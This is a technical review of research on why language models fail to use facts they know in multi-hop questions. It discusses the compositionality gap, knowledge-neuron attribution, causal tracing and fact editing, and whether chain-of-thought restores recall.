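# How language models fail to use stored facts in multi-step reasoning, and whether chain-of-thought restores recall

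## What it means to know a fact and fail to use it

Large language models learn many facts during training and can state most of the well-known ones when asked. Multi-hop questions require a model to combine two or more facts. A model can get such a question wrong even though it correctly answers a separate question about each fact, and researchers have been trying to find out why since about 2022.

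A typical example, from the dataset behind *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024), is "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" (The Caprice was a large Australian car.) The answer rests on two facts, which researchers write as fact triplets of subject, relation and object:

- (Holden Caprice, manufacturer, General Motors)
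- (General Motors, chairperson, Mary Barra)

Each fact the model must recall counts as one hop, so this is a two-hop question. The bridge entity is General Motors, which is the object of one triplet and the subject of the other but does not appear in the question. The answer in the 2024 dataset is Mary Barra.

Someone who knows about cars would first identify the company and then recall its chair. It is not at all clear that a language model does the same, and understanding what it might do instead requires some idea of how it gets from a question to an answer.

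### From question to answer

Nearly every model in this literature is a transformer. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, one layer at a time. Llama 3 8B, a small open model that turns up in many of the experiments, has 32 layers; its 70-billion-parameter sibling has 80. The vector at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

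$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, and $a$ and $f$ are what the two parts of the layer add to it.

The term $a$ comes from attention, which carries information between positions. At the last token of the Holden question, attention can bring in what the lower layers have computed at "Caprice". Attention at "Caprice" cannot bring in information from the last token, because each token has access only to itself and the tokens before it. The term $f$ comes from the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Researchers often describe the feed-forward layers as where a model stores its facts, and some link a single fact to a few dozen "knowledge neurons" inside them. After the top layer,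 the model turns the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next one.

A forward pass is a single run through the model's layers, from bottom to top. Information moves only upward during the pass, so layer 21 and above can use what layer 20 computes, but layer 10 cannot. To write a second token, the model adds the first to the text and runs again.

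A model's parametric knowledge consists of the facts it holds in its weights, as opposed to facts in the prompt. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with the mother of the singer of "Superstition". Models can name her when the prompt states that the singer is Stevie Wonder and that his mother is Lula. Naming her is harder when the prompt states neither fact. If the model then answers by combining the two facts without writing any intermediate step, it has done latent reasoning, and the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, exists only in its hidden states.

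The alternative is chain-of-thought (CoT), text that the model writes before its answer. Here the model might write, "General Motors makes the Holden Caprice, and its chairperson is Mary Barra." *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that models can answer two-hop questions this way but often fail when they have to answer immediately. Developers have trained many recent models to write CoT by default, in a thinking mode that users can sometimes switch off.

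### Ruling out ignorance

A model may answer the Holden question wrongly because it never learned who makes the car. To filter out such cases, experimenters ask the two single-hop questions separately ("Which company manufactures Holden Caprice?" and "Who is the chairperson of General Motors?") and keep the two-hop question only if the model gets both right. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* defines knowing a fact as giving an answer that matches the recorded object when asked about the subject and the relation. The study began with 4,550 two-hop questions, all about popular entities, and kept the 1,072 whose hops all three of its models knew.

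Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, sorted the two-hop questions in MQuAKE, a benchmark of chained facts, by how Llama 3 8B answered them. The model answered 609 correctly, along with both single hops. It failed 420 despite answering both hops correctly, and another 301 where it also failed at least one hop. Without the filter for correct single hops, all 721 failures would be counted together, although about two-fifths of them involve a missing fact. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, include only failures like the 420. Their model can correctly identify John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono as his spouse, and still get "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" wrong.

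Passing the filter is limited evidence that a model knows a fact, because the filter usually requires only one correct answer, which may depend on the wording. The dataset behind the Holden question has five wordings for each fact, including "Who is the head of General Motors?" and "Who presides over General Motors as its chairperson?", and a model could easily answer one correctly and miss another.

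Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, used questions about dates and the order of events to measure how much unstable knowledge contributes to apparent failures to combine facts. They included a question only if the model also answered every fact in it consistently across paraphrases. This removed 15 to 44% of the cases that the ordinary filter had let through and lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Unstable knowledge therefore explains some of the apparent failures, but most remained under the stricter test. The exception was base models, which lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Three of them were so inconsistent about single facts that fewer than five questions passed at any chain length, leaving almost no evidence of how well they combine facts.

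The answer key can also lead a filter to misjudge what a model knows. Holden was General Motors' Australian subsidiary, so a model that names Holden as the manufacturer has given a defensible answer, but a filter that compares it with the recorded answer will mark the fact as unknown.

A subtler limit has to do with what the single-hop question puts in front of the model. "Who is the chairperson of General Motors?" contains the words "General Motors". The two-hop question does not, and the model has to supply them itself. What the filter establishes is that the model can get from the written name to Mary Barra. That is a narrower ability than having the fact to hand whenever a computation calls for it. (It also says little about the facts that a model fails to state, since the weights may encode a fact that the model cannot recall on demand.)

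### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, gave this kind of failure a name and a number. The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, among those whose single hops it gets right:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{all hops right, combined question wrong}}{\text{all hops right}}$$

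*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) includes a small experiment with 20 two-hop chains. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, answered all 40 single-hop questions correctly but only 12 of the 20 combined questions, so its gap is 8/20, or 40%. When the combined questions were reworded, it answered 14 correctly, which reduces the gap to 30%. Gemma 3 1B also answered every single-hop question correctly. It got 11 combined questions right with each wording, but only 9 chains were right both times, so rewording fixed two chains and broke two others. The wording of the combined question matters as well as the wording of the hops, and with only 20 chains it can change the result considerably.

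For Llama 3 8B on Liu and colleagues' larger set of questions, the gap is 420/(609 + 420), or 41%. On three-hop and four-hop questions, it is about 59%.

Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, and found that the gap did not close as the models grew. The literature still tends to report this result. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) cites their work as showing that the gap is robust to model scale, and *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites it for the view that scale alone does not solve the problem.

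Later measurements found somewhat more benefit from size. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found that the gap fell from 72% to 39% between the 1-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and from 74% to 49% between the 1-billion and 32-billion versions of OLMo 2, another open model family. The gains shrank at larger sizes, and there were none between Llama 3 70B and the instruction-tuned 405B. Models trained to write out their reasoning did better than ordinary models of the same generation. DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. OpenAI discloses too little about either of its models to determine what caused the difference between them.

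These numbers are hard to compare directly with the GPT-3 result. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave the model ten worked examples in a bare input-and-output format and then a new input, rather than full questions. The figures above are also averages over four tasks. Two of those tasks, translating a word's opposite into Spanish and adding 100 to a number then doubling the result, involve no facts about named people or things.

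Comparing models of different sizes is also difficult because bigger models know more single facts. If each model is tested only on multi-hop questions whose component facts it knows, bigger models face a larger and probably more obscure set. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing models only on questions whose component facts they all know. It still finds that size helps only marginally when the models answer without CoT.

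The same paper reports that in 85% of the celebrity questions Press and colleagues used, the subject and the final answer occur together at least once in a single public training corpus. This was true of all 468 questions about the capital of a celebrity's country. A model could have learned to associate the celebrity with the city without combining two facts. Co-occurrence shows only that this was possible, not how often GPT-3 did it. If GPT-3 did, some of its correct answers didn't come from combining facts, and the true gap between knowing both facts and combining them was wider than Press and colleagues measured.

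### Three explanations

A model that can name the chairperson of General Motors may fail to do so when the question describes the company without naming it. Most experiments of the past few years test one of three explanations for this failure.

A model may fail to use a stored fact because it does not recall it. For example, the weights contain the fact that Mary Barra chairs General Motors, but a multi-step question that depends on this fact does not trigger its recall. Liu and colleagues attribute failures partly to weak recall. When Llama 3 8B and an older model, GPT-J, had stored every fact in the chain but still got the combined question wrong, the later facts appeared too weakly in the lower layers. If weak recall is the cause, strengthening it should correct some of the answers.

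A model can also recall a fact too late, or in a form that it cannot use. Suppose it identifies "General Motors" in layer 20, but the weights that link General Motors to Mary Barra are in layer 10. Balesni and colleagues point out that the forward pass has then already passed the layer it needed. Biran and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their failed cases. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different obstacle in a small transformer trained on artificial facts. The model's lower layers represented the bridge entity correctly, but for facts that had appeared only on their own in training, the upper layers had not learned to reason from that representation.

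In some errors, models seem to complete the first hop but not the second. The small models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* typically went wrong by answering with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues saw a related asymmetry in Llama 2, where signs of the first hop grew clearly stronger from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, while signs of the second stayed roughly level.

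Finally, the model may take a shortcut, going from the words of the question to an answer without recalling every fact in the chain. For example, "Holden" and "chairperson" might together suggest the name of a car executive, right or wrong. When the name is right, the score doesn't distinguish the shortcut from recall, so a correct answer alone doesn't show that the model recalled the facts. Biran and colleagues screen for shortcuts by deleting part of the question. If the model still produces Yoko Ono for "The spouse of the performer is", with the song left out, they drop the question.

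All three explanations could be true at once, for different questions or different models. Each would lead us to expect CoT to help, so the fact that it helps doesn't show which is right. Once the model has written "General Motors", the name appears in the text, as it does in the single-hop question. This gives the model a familiar cue for the fact it had failed to recall, makes the name available again from the bottom layer up, and removes much of the need for a shortcut. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to look inside the network, and they first need a way to detect whether a particular fact is active there.

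## Finding the neurons linked to a fact

Researchers can check whether a model recalls a fact during a harder task by first finding the parts of the network that help it state the fact, then observing those parts during the task. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for finding them that is still in use. It links each fact to about four neurons in the feed-forward layers. This link doesn't establish that the neurons store the fact, and later work has given several reasons to doubt that they do.

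### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The method rests on a description of feed-forward layers from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. A layer's neurons sit between its two matrices, and their activations are the numbers that come out of the nonlinear function. Each neuron $i$ has its own vector of weights in the first matrix, its key $k_i$, and another in the second, its value $v_i$. Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

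$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the incoming hidden state and $f$ is the nonlinear function. When the hidden state matches a neuron's key, $x \cdot k_i$ is large and the layer adds a large multiple of that neuron's value to its output. The value makes some words more likely to come next. In the simplest imaginable case, one neuron's key would match "The capital of Ireland is" and its value would favour "Dublin".

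Real neurons are much less tidy. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model and retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, such as text about television shows or text ending in the word "substitutes". The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, the value's highest-scoring word matched the actual next word of the neuron's top example for at most about 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% by chance. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's highest-scoring word was different from that of every neuron in it. The key-value description therefore fits the layer's arithmetic well, but it doesn't imply that any one neuron holds a fact.

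### Scoring a neuron

Dai and colleagues worked with BERT-base, an early transformer that fills in blanks and can use the words on both sides of them. It has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each. Given a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they wanted to know how much each neuron contributes at the blank to the probability of "Dublin". They measured this with integrated gradients, a general method for dividing up responsibility for a network's output:

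$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) = \bar{w}_i^{(l)} \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha \bar{w}_i^{(l)})}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\, d\alpha$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $w_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and $\bar{w}_i^{(l)}$ is the value it takes when BERT reads the prompt normally.
- $P_x(\cdot)$ is the probability of the correct answer to prompt $x$ when the experimenter fixes the neuron's activation at the value in brackets.
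- The fraction is the gradient, which is how quickly that probability changes as the activation changes.
- $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, which takes the neuron from zero up to its normal activation.

A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps.

The integral adds up the small changes in the answer's probability as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value. When only one neuron varies, as in the formula, the exact total is $P_x(\bar{w}_i^{(l)}) - P_x(0)$, which is how much the probability drops when the neuron is set to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.55 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.05. Measuring the gradient only at the normal activation could miss this contribution, because the probability may already have levelled off there.

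For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept every neuron whose score exceeded 20% of the highest score. If the highest score were 0.05, the cut-off would be 0.01.

Some of the neurons that pass the cut-off have little to do with the fact. For example, a neuron that helps BERT produce any noun would also make "Dublin" more likely. To remove such neurons, Dai and colleagues prompted BERT for each fact in nearly nine wordings on average, and at first kept only the neurons that passed the cut-off in more than 70% of them. They assumed that different wordings would share the neurons for the fact but not the incidental ones. They then raised or lowered the 70% threshold in steps of five percentage points, separately for each type of relation, until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The small number of neurons per fact is therefore a result of how they set the threshold, and doesn't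 show how compactly BERT stores facts.

The filter can also let through neurons that aren't specific to the fact. A neuron that helps whenever the answer is a city will pass, because it helps with every wording of "The capital of Ireland is ___". The only way to check for this is to compare the neurons chosen for different facts.

### What the chosen neurons do

Dai and colleagues made that comparison on 27,738 facts covering 34 relations. As a baseline, they ran the same pipeline with each neuron's raw activation in place of its attribution score.

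| | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by raw activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, neurons set to zero | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.2% | −1.3% |

Attribution picked fairly specific neurons. Two facts about capitals shared a little over one neuron on average, and a fact about a capital and one about an occupation usually shared none. The most active neurons were far more generic, and changing them made almost no difference.

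The changes in probability are relative. A 29% drop takes "Dublin" from 0.60 to about 0.43, which may well leave it as BERT's first choice. The selection procedure also guarantees part of the drop, because it picks neurons whose removal lowers the answer's probability. Doubling the activations is a somewhat more independent test, because the scoring never raises a neuron's activation above its normal value.

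Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts in BERT by changing the values of about four neurons per fact. They subtracted the vector for the old answer and added a multiple of the vector for the new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons. They presented the method as a proof of concept.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in a different way. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and, unlike BERT, reads only from left to right. Their method, causal tracing, needs three runs of the model on the same prompt:

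1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenters save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, the Space Needle, before the first layer. The model loses much of the information about what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer. The layers above it then compute as usual.

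Replacing an activation with one from elsewhere, as in the third run, is known as patching. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored state carried information that the prediction uses. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where that information is. In symbols, with $P$ for the clean run, $P_*$ for the corrupted run and $P_{*,h}$ for the run that restores hidden state $h$,

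$$\text{total effect} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

where $o$ is the correct answer.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 points. Restoring states near the top of the network at the last token of the prompt helped a good deal, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them. More surprisingly, restoring a single hidden state much earlier, around layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points on average.

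Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of the feed-forward layers and of attention separately. Restoring a single layer's output made a negligible difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. From this they proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

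Causal tracing links a fact to a region of the network. Ten feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL contain 64,000 neurons, and the method doesn't single out four of them or show that four would be enough. Meng and colleagues treat a layer's entire second matrix as the memory, with each fact spread across it, and note that this differs from the neuron-by-neuron view. Their map is also an average, so individual facts can differ from it. The decisive token is usually the last one in the name, but for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi".

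The two methods' results also differ on depth. Dai and colleagues found most of their neurons in the top layers of BERT, whereas causal tracing points to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. These results may not conflict, because the models are very different and the measurements come from different positions in the text. Dai and colleagues measured neurons at the blank, where the model has to produce the answer, while the early site that Meng and colleagues found is at the subject, where the model may be retrieving the answer.

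To test their account, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix $W$ of one middle layer as a table that maps keys to values. It computes a key $k_*$ for the subject and a value $v_*$ that makes the model give a new answer, then changes $W$ so that $Wk_* = v_*$ while disturbing other entries as little as possible. When tested on false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one in essentially every case. After editing the neurons picked out by the attribution method instead, the false answer was more probable in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model. Editing knowledge neurons was therefore of little use for rewriting facts in GPT-2 XL, regardless of the results in BERT.

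### Whether the neurons store facts

If knowledge neurons store a model's facts, the procedure for finding them should not work equally well for things that are not facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it on grammar in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They gave BERT sentences in which the missing word was "this", "that", "these" or "those", and ran the same scoring, cut-off and filter. The procedure found two neurons, one for singular words and one for plural. The plural neuron appeared for every tested pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun. Setting it to zero made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely and most singular ones more likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not a plural word but tends to occur before plural nouns.

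These grammar neurons were in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts, and were about as concentrated. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", or regularities in which words go together, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge. The first claim seems right to both critics and defenders of the method, but the second depends on how one defines knowledge. Finding grammar neurons in a layer also doesn't rule out that the layer stores facts.

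Their editing results are harder to dismiss. Zeroing the grammar neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the right and wrong form, even though the probabilities moved in the expected direction. ROME changed answers much more reliably but only in one direction, a limitation Meng and colleagues had acknowledged. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with Rome but still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada. This matters for multi-hop questions because a model that can recall a fact from only one kind of cue may fail to recall it when the question supplies another.

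Successful editing is also weaker evidence of where a fact is stored than it seems. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at various layers. If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact, but it didn't. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

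ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. But when they repeated the comparison with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up at others. If so, a successful edit shows that the layer can influence the answer, but is weak evidence of where the fact was stored before. The same caution applies to the edits that Dai and colleagues made to single neurons.

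A model may also have more than one set of neurons for the same fact. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) first reported this and called the neurons "degenerate", a term from biology for different parts that can do the same job. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024), Chen, Cao and colleagues developed a way to divide a fact's neurons into sets that can each express it. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's sets lowered the answer's probability by 9.3% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6%, so one remaining set was usually enough to express the fact. Suppressing a set occasionally raised the probability. If switching off one set changes little, an experimenter therefore can't conclude that the set plays no part in recalling the fact, or that the model has no other way to recall it.

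The filter's assumption that different wordings of a fact use the same neurons is also doubtful. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured how many of a fact's neurons appear for more than one wording. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts fell below their consistency threshold under all three attribution methods they tried. That percentage depends on the threshold, but overlap was low even among the facts they counted as consistent, where on average fewer than a fifth of the neurons appeared for more than one wording.

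Chen and colleagues then tried to erase facts by removing the neurons for a single wording. For inconsistent facts, the erasure hardly carried over to other wordings, scoring 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts. Removing the neurons for all the wordings together carried over better but roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. They conclude that for most facts the neurons are specific to the question's wording. This is a problem for using them on two-hop questions, which word the request in yet another way.

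### Routing neurons in GPT-2 Small

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, argues that some knowledge neurons don't hold information about particular facts. The study examined the final feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters, and first identified 27 neurons that seemed to have general roles. For example, some respond to how predictable the text is, and others push the model towards common words such as "the" and "in". Balogh calls these routing neurons.

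Balogh then applied integrated gradients to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each. On average, about seven of each 20 were routing neurons, and eight neurons each made the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts. If those eight stored individual facts, they should not rank highly for prompts about subjects as different as Paris, Jupiter and gold.

Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 of the 20 prompts and clearly fell for only one. Balogh argues that these neurons push the output towards common words, so removing them lets through an answer that attention has already supplied. On this view, integrated gradients finds neurons that strongly influence the output rather than neurons that store the fact.

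The rise in the answer's probability is odd, because under the formula, removing a neuron with a high positive score should lower it. Removing 20 at once could still raise it if the neurons interact, or if the ranking included neurons with large negative scores. The test also differs from that of Dai and colleagues, who used about four neurons per fact and filtered them across wordings. The filter alone would not have removed the routing neurons, since a neuron that matters for every prompt also matters for every wording. But Dai and colleagues found almost no overlap between facts with different relations, which suggests that few such neurons passed the filter in BERT.

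The result is also limited to the last layer, where one would not expect to find stored facts, because causal tracing places recall in the middle layers of GPT models. Balogh found no comparable routing structure in any earlier layer, accepts that middle feed-forward layers may well promote correct answers, and leaves open whether BERT's neurons store facts. The study does show that a neuron can have a high attribution score without any particular connection to the fact. Anyone applying the method to a new model needs to check for this, most simply by seeing whether the same neurons come up for unrelated facts.

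### What a high activation can show

Once a fact's neurons have been found, their activation can be used as a sign of recall. The study behind the Holden question does this with its KN Score, which averages activation over the neurons for a fact. The best support for such a measure comes from a test that Dai and colleagues ran on sentences from the web. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 in sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out. The average was 0.019 in sentences that mentioned only the subject, with a random word blanked out, and −0.018 in unrelated sentences.

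The neurons also responded to the relation between the two names. The neurons linked to Dublin being the capital of Ireland reached an activation of 6.36 on a sentence that described Dublin as the capital and largest city, but 1.27 on one that described it as an iconic destination. Higher activation on one prompt than on another is therefore some evidence that the model is treating the first prompt more like a request for the fact.

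The same neurons' activations have to be compared across prompts, because a high activation on its own means very little. Neurons chosen for their raw activation averaged 2.47 on sentences about the fact and 2.24 on unrelated ones. A high activation also doesn't show which answer the model is representing. Some of the neurons for Ireland's capital also serve other capitals, so they might be active because the question is about capitals in general. Methods such as the logit lens and Patchscopes try to read the name itself from a hidden state. To show that the answer depends on the neurons in a given prompt, an experimenter has to change their activations and check whether the answer changes.

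Low activation is even more ambiguous. The model may have failed to recall the fact, or may have recalled it through other neurons, perhaps ones linked to a different wording.

A neuron can be a useful sign that the model is using a fact even if it doesn't store that fact, so defenders of the method can accept most of this criticism. Hase and colleagues similarly argue that causal tracing still shows where information is during a forward pass, even if it doesn't show where to edit. Chen and colleagues keep the neuron as their unit because it is natural and makes claims easy to check, but they improve the method by favouring neurons that score consistently high across wordings. Erasing an inconsistent fact from Llama 3 8B using these neurons raised perplexity by only 9%, and the score for how well the erasure carried over to other wordings was 0.30, up from 0.04. They also found that attention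 helps determine which of the neurons become active, so a fuller account of recall would have to include attention.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) supports looking at neurons, but it searches for ones that respond to one entity across many different questions about it, whereas Dai and colleagues used many wordings of one question. It finds small groups of neurons in the early layers that seem to give the model access to what it knows about an entity, though not for every entity. For the Holden question, such neurons for General Motors might be a better sign of the first hop than neurons for any single fact about the company.

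The attribution method is still in use. For example, *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses it to find and strengthen neurons linked to knowledge about social bias. In all the method's original tests, BERT recalled one fact at a time by filling in a single word. Dai and colleagues left open whether a transformer can also use its stored knowledge for reasoning.

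## Knowledge neurons measured during two-hop questions

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, the 2024 study behind the Holden question, extended the attribution method from single facts to two-hop questions. The researchers found the neurons linked to each of the two facts and measured their activity while a model combined the facts. They then raised or lowered that activity to see whether the answers changed. They concluded that models often fail to recall facts they know, that this causes more than a third of the errors, and that CoT strengthens recall. The neurons became less active in two-hop questions and more active with CoT, but a change in recall is only one possible explanation.

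### The questions and the neurons

The dataset is called TFRKN, for Two-hop Factual Reasoning for Knowledge Neurons. The researchers started from the 500 most viewed entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts, because models are more likely to recall facts about popular things. They chose relations by hand and extracted pairs of linked facts. The 4,550 questions cover 213 combinations of relations, such as manufacturer followed by chairperson. ChatGPT wrote these questions and the different wordings of each single-hop question.

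The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B were tested on the 1,072 questions that passed the filter for known facts. Without CoT, Mistral answered 64.1% of the two-hop questions correctly, Llama 2 47.5% and Llama 3 69.0%, so their compositionality gaps are 36%, 53% and 31%. Llama 3's gap is smaller than the 41% that Liu and colleagues' figures imply for the same model, possibly because TFRKN covers only popular entities.

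Much larger models still fail this way. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning switched off. They correctly answered only 37 to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, although they had stored every fact involved.

To find the neurons, the researchers used integrated gradients, as Dai and colleagues had, but adapted the score to answers of more than one token, such as "Mary Barra". They scored each neuron separately for every token of the answer and took the average:

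$$\overline{\mathrm{Attr}}(w_i^{(l)}) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathrm{Attr}_k(w_i^{(l)})$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\mathrm{Attr}_k$ is the usual attribution score with the $k$-th token as the target.

They then kept the neurons that passed the cut-off in more than 20% of a fact's wordings. This filter is lenient. If a fact has five wordings, a neuron has to pass in only two, whereas Dai and colleagues started from a requirement of 70%. The average fact had 22 to 28 selected neurons, depending on the model. Mistral has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons in total. In the example the researchers plot, the selected neurons are in the middle and final layers.

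The sets of neurons are fairly specific to their facts. Across 6,000 random pairs of facts, the average number of shared neurons was 1.0 in Mistral, 2.7 in Llama 2 and 3.7 in Llama 3. The Llama 3 average cannot be quite right, since a median of 3 and a maximum of 4 would limit it to 3.5. The low overlap is reassuring because, in Balogh's results for GPT-2 Small, the same few neurons appeared repeatedly for unrelated facts.

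### Whether a fact keeps its neurons

A fact's KN Score is the average activation of its neurons:

$$\text{KN Score} = \frac{1}{|\omega|}\sum_{w_i^{(l)} \in \omega} w_i^{(l)}$$

where $\omega$ is the fact's set of neurons and $|\omega|$ is the number of neurons in it. The researchers computed the score once while the model answered the single-hop question, and again, over the same neurons, while it answered the two-hop question. They took a lower score in the two-hop question to mean weaker recall.

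Llama and Mistral models have gated feed-forward layers, which multiply each neuron's activation by a second number before passing it on. The score's formula leaves out this number, so a neuron's contribution to the score can rise while its effect on the model falls. The formula also doesn't specify the token at which to read the activation. This matters most with CoT, where the model may write dozens of tokens before it answers.

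The researchers also assume that a model recalls a fact through the same neurons in every context, which they describe as a cornerstone of the experiments. If Llama 3 recalls General Motors' chairperson through other neurons when the question describes the company without naming it, the KN Score will fall even though the model still recalls the fact.

As a small check, they wrote eight sentences that all three models complete with "Paris". Two rely on the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and the other six lead to the name in other ways, such as through the Louvre or the Eiffel Tower. The fact's neurons scored between 1.98 and 2.27 on the two sentences about the capital and between 1.10 and 1.80 on the others, so their scores depend on more than whether the model is about to write "Paris".

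This check is useful, but it doesn't test the assumption, because the two sentences about the capital closely resemble the wording that the method uses to find the neurons. A proper test needs a prompt that requires the fact but expresses it very differently, as a two-hop question does.

The results from Chen and colleagues count against the assumption. Most facts in Llama 3 8B, and 55% in Llama 2 7B, did not keep the same neurons across wordings. For these facts, suppressing or amplifying the neurons found with one wording strongly affected the answer to that wording, while doing the same to neurons found with the fact's other wordings had much less effect. TFRKN's filter removes neurons that appear for only one wording, which should help somewhat, but a neuron that appears for two wordings out of five may well be inactive for a sixth.

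### Lower activation in two-hop questions

In all three models, both facts had lower KN Scores in the two-hop question than on their own. For example, Mistral's average score for the first-hop fact was 2.44 when the model answered the single-hop question. In the two-hop question it was 10.84% lower, or

$$2.44 \times (1 - 0.1084) \approx 2.18$$

The drops range from 8.2% to 13.2% across two facts in each of three models. The researchers infer that the models either fail to recall the bridge entity or struggle to identify the second relation.

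An average fall of this size could mean that recall was slightly weaker in every question, or that it failed completely in some questions and was normal in the rest. The Paris sentences give a rough idea of how far the score might fall when recall fails completely. Sentences that didn't ask for the capital scored on average 23% lower than those that did in Mistral, 30% lower in Llama 3 and 38% lower in Llama 2. If those figures were typical, complete failure in a third to a half of the questions could produce an average fall of about 11%. But one fact is far too little to calibrate the score. The averages also combine questions that the models got right with ones they got wrong, so they don't show whether recall was weaker when the models answered incorrectly.

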